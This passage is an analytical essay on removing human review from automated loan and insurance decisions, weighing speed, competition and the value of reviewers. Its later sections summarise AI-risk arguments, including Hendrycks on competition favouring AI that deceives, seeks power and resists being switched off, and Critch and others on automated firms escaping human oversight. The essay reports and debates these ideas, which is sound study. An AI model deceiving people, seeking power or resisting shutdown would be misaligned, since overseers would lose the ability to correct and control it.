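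Under the 2024 wording, a firm could withhold an appeal if it would be bad for the consumer, whereas the 2026 wording allows it to withhold a review that would be too great a burden on the business. Speed alone still doesn't justify withholding a review, because the review takes place after the decision and doesn't delay anyone else's loan. Firms are more likely to cite cost. If a lender earns $40 on a $300 loan, an $8 review looks reasonable, but an hour-long review costing $48 may not. People who borrow small amounts, often those with the least money, could then have the weakest right to a review.

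The lender could also spread the cost of reviews over all its refusals. If it refuses 100 people and 5 of them ask for an hour-long review, it spends $240, or $2.40 per refusal. Whether that is commercially reasonable depends on whether the cost is compared with a single loan or with the whole business. Colorado's attorney general, who enforces the law and can write rules under it, could settle which comparison applies. The attorney general could also make clear that a review isn't unreasonable merely because rival lenders don't offer one. Otherwise, lenders that had all dropped human review to keep up with each other could cite its absence as the commercial standard.

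## Arguments for and against treating commercial speed as a reason

Most of a lender's customers could wait until tomorrow for an answer. The laws on automated decisions leave open the moral question of whether the lender's choice to answer today is a good reason to take people out of the decision.

### Four positions

Companies that advertise instant answers usually present speed as a benefit that customers choose. A woman whose boiler has broken spends another night in a cold house if her loan takes a day, and some of the Nigerian borrowers had medical expenses to pay. Delay is hardest on people without savings, since anyone with €300 in the bank can pay the plumber before a loan arrives. Some economic theory also supports the case for speed. In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) cite models of service markets in which competition over delivery times leaves buyers better off,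 and in which faster firms charge more and win a larger share of the market. If people pay for a fast service and use it again, a regulator needs a good reason to overrule their choice by slowing it down.

Critics of this view reply that a firm can't excuse what it gives up by pointing to a deadline it set itself. If a restaurant promises delivery in ten minutes and its drivers run red lights, the promise explains why they did so but doesn't justify it. European Digital Rights made a similar point when it described the proposed GDPR change as circular. These critics can accept that customers prefer quick answers, but they object to concluding from this that there is no time for a person to look, because the firm could make time by promising less.

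A third group would count speed in the firm's favour, but weigh it against what could go wrong. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, point out that a word processor should respond quickly, but that a slower response may be better when an algorithm is helping someone decide on parole. The comparison can be written as a rule. A person should review a case before the decision takes effect if

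q × d × L × (1 − r) > w + c

Here q is the chance that the software's decision is wrong, and L is the loss if it is. The reviewer's contribution is d, the share of wrong decisions that she would correct, minus any new mistakes she would make. The share of the loss that the firm would make good later anyway is r. On the other side, w is what the wait costs everyone involved, including lost sales, and c is the cost of the review. The figures below are invented:

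| Decision | q | L | d | r | Value of reviewing first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a clear loan | 2% | €250 | 0.5 | 0 | €2.50 |
| Approve a doubtful loan | 20% | €250 | 0.5 | 0 | €25 |
| Refuse a claim, when 5% of people appeal | 10% | €400 | 0.5 | 5% | €19 |
| Refuse a claim, when staff recheck every refusal within a week | 10% | €400 | 0.5 | 90% | €2 |
| Take an action that nobody can undo | 0.1% | €10 million | 0.5 | 0 | €5,000 |
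| Take the same action, with a reviewer who always follows the machine | 0.1% | €10 million | 0 | 0 | €0 |

If the wait costs €5 and the review €8, the doubtful loan and the refusal that few people appeal are worth reviewing first, but the clear loan and the refusal that staff will recheck are not. For the woman with the broken boiler, a day's wait might cost €20 instead of €5. That would raise the total from €13 to €28, so even a doubtful application from her should get an instant answer.

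Finally, many managers would accept all of this and say that they have no choice. If only one lender restores human review, it loses customers to its rivals, as in the two-lender game, so they argue that regulators should decide, because regulators can bind every firm at once. Budish and colleagues reason similarly when they blame the exchanges' rules for the race in stock trading.

### Do customers want speed itself?

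Across five experiments with simulated travel and dating websites, Buell and Norton found that people could prefer a site that took longer and showed its work to one that returned identical results at once. This challenges the assumption, made by defenders of customer choice, that people dislike waiting as such. In one experiment, participants searched for a flight while watching either an ordinary progress bar or a running account of the search. Buell and Norton called the effect the labor illusion and attributed it to reciprocity, meaning that people who see a service making an effort for them feel they owe it something in return.

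The effect has limits. According to Agile Brand Guide's *Labor illusion*, visible effort made participants even less happy with the dating site when it suggested an unsuitable match. A lender that refuses someone after a day of visible work may likewise anger them more than one that refuses at once. The waits on the websites were also short, so the experiments can't show how many people would wait overnight for a loan.

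Parcel delivery records suggest that longer waits work similarly. Customers give higher ratings when the tracking shows activity late in the journey. For a parcel that takes 100 hours to arrive, moving the average update from hour 20 to hour 80 raises the expected rating about as much as delivering the parcel 27 hours sooner. A lender could test this by telling waiting applicants when an employee opens their file.

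People also judge slow predictions differently depending on whether they come from an algorithm or a person. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 participants and 14,184 responses. Participants judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate and were less willing to rely on them, but judged a person's slow predictions to be more accurate. They took slowness as a sign of effort in both cases, but thought that prediction was hard for people and easy for computers, so effort improved their opinion only of the human predictions.

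Other research is less clear about slow machines, so it would be unwise to assume that people will always distrust them. Park and colleagues found that a slower algorithm improved users' assessments of its accuracy. This need not conflict with the seven studies, since a person can trust a system less and judge its accuracy better. But Neuroscience News' *Faster AI Isn't Always Perceived as Better* describes a newer study in which people may have taken an AI system's slower answers as a sign of quality. Perhaps users of recent AI systems have come to expect harder questions to take longer.

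The result about people is encouraging for lenders. If applicants think a careful person should take time, telling them "an employee will read your application tomorrow" may lose fewer sales than telling them "your application is processing". However, none of these studies measured how many people abandoned a purchase, and an applicant can respect a slow answer and still buy elsewhere.

The experiments also show that a firm could easily cheat by displaying an animation of someone checking documents when nobody is, and customers might value the service more. Neuroscience News raises the related worry that people who equate slowness with quality may trust slow systems too much. Customer satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a review is worth having, as it is for the quality of a quick decision.

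What people pay for is better evidence of how much they value speed, and few Europeans used instant transfers where banks charged extra for them. But a regulator can learn little from an average customer in no hurry about one who urgently needs to fix a broken boiler. A firm that offers only instant answers also cannot cite its sales as proof that customers want speed.

### Expectations that a firm has created

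Critics of self-imposed deadlines think that customers' expectation of an answer in seconds should carry less weight if lenders created it through years of advertising than if it existed beforehand. Otherwise, a firm could advertise instant decisions, wait until customers were used to them, and then say that human review would disappoint them. John Kenneth Galbraith made a broader version of this argument in *The Affluent Society* (1958). He argued that if producers create the wants they satisfy, satisfying those wants is a poor measure of how much good production does.

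Another practical reason to discount these expectations is that the firm can reverse them. A lender can change its advertisements next month, but it can't repair a customer's broken boiler. If a slogan made people impatient, some may become patient again when it disappears.

The opposing argument starts from Friedrich Hayek's 1961 reply to Galbraith. Hayek argued that people learn to want almost everything beyond food, shelter and sex from the society around them, and that nobody thinks music or literature is worthless for that reason. Banks likewise taught customers to expect cash machines that work at midnight, but someone who needs cash for a taxi home benefits just as much as if she had always wanted such machines. If the origin of a desire decided whether it counted, regulators could dismiss most improvements in service.

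Customers also plan around what firms promise. A builder who has read that his insurer pays for stolen tools within minutes may keep less cash in reserve. If the insurer quietly changes to a three-day review, he can't buy new tools in time for Monday's job. The harm to him is the same even though his expectation came from an advertisement. If anything, the insurer owes him more because it encouraged him to rely on fast payment.

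Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different decisions. The builder's reliance is a reason for the insurer to pay his claim quickly, or to give him notice before the service changes, but not to make the same promise to next year's customers, who have not yet relied on it. An insurer that finds its quick decisions unreliable can keep its promise to existing policyholders while it rewrites the advertisement.

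A firm may also be wrong about what customers expect. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, recalls a familiar example from sociology in which customers wrongly believe that a bank is failing, withdraw their money and so make it fail. Similarly, merchants who believe that no customer will wait may build checkouts where waiting is impossible, and then never see a customer wait. Part of the expectation of speed then comes from the checkout page rather than from shoppers themselves. A lender could use the waiting test suggested for the furniture shop to estimate how much comes from each.

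### Would anyone have looked properly?

Any argument for keeping human review assumes that the reviewer makes a difference. The rule above multiplies everything on the left by d, so if d is zero, even a €10 million loss gives no reason to wait for a signature. For the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a refusal, d must have been close to zero. In the large trial of car loans, people did worse than the machine on complex applications, which would make d negative there.

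It is fairer to compare instant software with the best human review a firm could have afforded than with the review it happened to have. A firm that makes the second comparison can conveniently conclude that its old review was a formality and that nothing was lost by removing it. But if its employees had only ten seconds a case, their poor results are evidence about ten-second reviews, and it would be odd if running the review badly gave the firm a better excuse for abolishing it.

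People don't always accept a machine's advice without question when they have time to think. *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support* (van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which participants looked at X-rays for broken bones, with advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person. Participants took longer to respond when they thought the advice came from an algorithm. Slower responses aren't necessarily more accurate, and the paper describes a known tendency to reject algorithmic advice even when it is better than a person's. But the result suggests that the habit of approving whatever the screen shows comes from working conditions as much as from human nature.

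Removing a sham reviewer can help the people affected. The firm then has to admit that the software decides, and under Article 22 of the GDPR a refused applicant can ask for a person to review the decision properly.

On the other hand, an employee with no influence over individual cases still sees what is going on. One of ProPublica's sources, for example, was a former Cigna doctor, and there would have been no such witness if software had done the job. This is a reason to keep informed people near the process, with access to the results and protection if they complain, but it doesn't require one of them to review every loan.

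### Is competition an excuse?

Managers often exaggerate how much competition forces them to decide in seconds. Lemonade's staff still work on many of its claims, and the lender in Zhejiang brought its loan officers back after relying on AI alone. Both firms faced competition and still used people in at least some cases. A lender can cite competition as a reason to decide quickly on applicants it would otherwise lose, but not on clear refusals, which lose it no sales.

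Real competitive pressure may excuse a lender for not restoring human review when its rivals don't, but not for lobbying against a rule that would bind them all. A firm that wanted to slow down but couldn't would welcome such a rule. Until there is one, the firm can still take steps that would lose it few customers, such as rechecking its refusals the next day or publishing how often it reverses them.

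Leaving everything to regulators also has a weakness, because governments compete too. A country with strict rules may lose lenders to a country with loose ones, or fear that it will. Its government can then make the same excuse as firms do, with "other countries would take our firms" in place of "our rivals would take our customers". This risk is smaller for consumer loans than for many other products, since a government can apply its rules to anyone who lends to its residents, wherever the lender is based.

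### The argument from competition in AI risk

Some writers on AI risk think the pressure that takes loan officers out of small decisions could eventually take people out of most important ones. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) tells a fictional story in which companies at first check their AI systems' work carefully. After months or years without a correction, they remove the checks "in the name of efficiency". They later give the systems vague goals, access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, because companies that refuse lose to those that agree.

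Hendrycks, who works at the Center for AI Safety, bases the argument on three conditions that produce natural selection in any population. Its members must vary, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. Lending software meets all three because lenders use different programs, they build each version from the last or copy a rival's, and the programs that bring in more business spread. If applicants and merchants reward speed, and nobody notices the slow damage from poor decisions, the fast programs will take over even if every lender has good intentions.

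He goes further and argues that the AI systems that spread will tend to be selfish. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, so it will usually earn more. A system is also more likely to survive if a company can't easily switch it off. Over many generations, he expects competition to favour deception and power-seeking. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws heavily on his paper and warns that AI systems could become irreversibly embedded in society.

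Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, puts less weight on what any one system is like. In his story of a "production web", companies automate their management with software, and companies that do not automate fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster than any person can follow, until human directors no longer know whether the companies serve them. In a second version, engineering is automated before management, and the story ends the same way. In a third, governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and prosper, and the strict countries give in. Critch argues that competition can produce the same outcome whichever company or machine takes each step, so making each system safe is not enough. He also wants to reduce the competitive pressure to a tolerable level.

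One objection is that software which did what its owners wanted would warn the directors in time for them to stop it. But suppose the software meets the directors every week to check its plans, and those meetings make the company slower than its rivals. The directors may tell it to skip the meetings, even after it warns them that its decisions will fit their wishes less well. They get the speed they asked for, but like the loan officers in the two-lender game, every board may wish that the others would slow down too.

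Kulveit and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, one that doesn't depend on selfish machines or a sudden seizure of power. In the conference version, *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, they expect people to lose influence because machines become more competitive at almost everything, including work, decision-making, art and companionship. As Jedlička summarises the argument, companies stop needing human workers, AI-made content reshapes culture, and governments run by AI stay effective but lose their democratic controls. Each replacement may look sensible by itself, but together they would leave people with institutions that no longer serve them and that they have no means to change.

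### What the critics say

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich dispute the claim about selfishness. They accept that evolution can happen outside biology but argue that it becomes less Darwinian the more someone directs it from above. In *Will humanity be subjugated by superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding, in which people have selected for friendliness and obedience. He thinks AI systems are unlikely to become power-hungry even in a highly competitive race. According to a summary reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, he makes an exception for systems that people allow to "go feral" and evolve blindly. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he nevertheless treats Darwinian selection as a proven source of selfish creatures and finds it strange that other writers on AI risk neglect it.

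*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) takes the same view further. It argues that AI systems will be submissive because developers select them for usefulness, and that the danger is that they flatter their users and confirm unhealthy beliefs. Hendrycks also expects flattery, but sees it as another way for a system to spread without being useful.

These criticisms do little to weaken the part of the argument about speed, because competition can reduce human oversight even if every machine remains obedient. Breeders select for the traits they want, and if lenders select their software, it will likewise suit lenders. An obedient program with no drive for power can still cause harm by approving unaffordable loans in one second. Flattery also suits the checkout, where customers want to hear an instant yes.

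Jedlička's criticism goes deeper, because he doubts that people would let the process continue. He objects that *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict and organised resistance. Quoting the historian Alex Roland, he says technology "opens the door", but people decide whether to go through it. Brazil's night limits, Britain's payment holds and the American state laws on medical refusals support his argument, since in each case people saw the harm and resisted it.

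*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* calls the economic part of the argument "unconvincing as stated", but finds one version of the threat distinct and worth considering, in which AI systems are partly misaligned but don't seek power. People who lose their wages might still own shares in the automated companies and live well on the income. Not every aristocrat became poorer when the aristocracy lost influence during industrialisation. But living on such income depends on owning assets and on courts and governments continuing to protect the owners.

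None of these stories is evidence in the way the Mexican or London studies are. Hendrycks and Critch both present theirs as fiction, and the plateau in automated lending and claims shows that competition doesn't always push in one direction. But the stories do describe a mechanism that already operates on a small scale, which is a reason to ask where it would stop.

### From small loans to decisions that nobody can undo

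Lenders and regulators can learn from mistakes in small loans. A lender makes thousands of these loans, sees within weeks which ones fail, and can change its software before the next batch. A regulator can compare lenders and order refunds. Even if competition removes review too early, the harm is limited and measurable. Jedlička's optimism about resistance is justified here, as long as the people harmed can find out and complain.

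Removing human review may be harder to reverse than any individual decision. If every lender closes its underwriting department, experienced staff will find other work and nobody will train replacements. If a regulator later requires a person to review doubtful applications, few people will know how. This is the most plausible link between checkout loans and the larger worry about AI. Even if the software has no goal of staying in use, a series of individually reversible decisions can leave a society dependent on software it can't quickly replace.

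For a single decision with permanent effects, there is no next batch. Critch illustrates this with two countries that use AI to detect an attack. In one version, each country's system retaliates automatically, a fault triggers it, and everyone dies. In the other, people watch the screens but have public orders to retaliate if the system reports an attack, so the fault has the same result. These reviewers have time to press the button but aren't allowed to doubt the system's report, so their d is zero, as it nearly was for the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. Adding reviewers helps only if the two governments also give them independent information and the right to wait.

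Competition makes delay hardest to arrange where it matters most. A lender that waits a day loses some customers, while a government at war may believe that waiting means defeat. There is also no natural limit to how short decision times can get. Hendrycks notes that if computers think a million times faster than people, one second gives them the equivalent of about 11 days, so each side can always find a reason to shorten the other's time. Critch observes that slow wars leave more chances for someone to make peace.

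The argument that customers choose speed barely applies to such decisions, because most of the people affected are not customers and did not choose speed. Competition still explains why a government might hurry, and might even excuse one that can't slow down alone. But the usual remedy for a harmful commercial race is to let it continue, measure the damage and then write a rule for everyone. If a decision can't be undone, governments would have to agree on the rule before any damage occurred.
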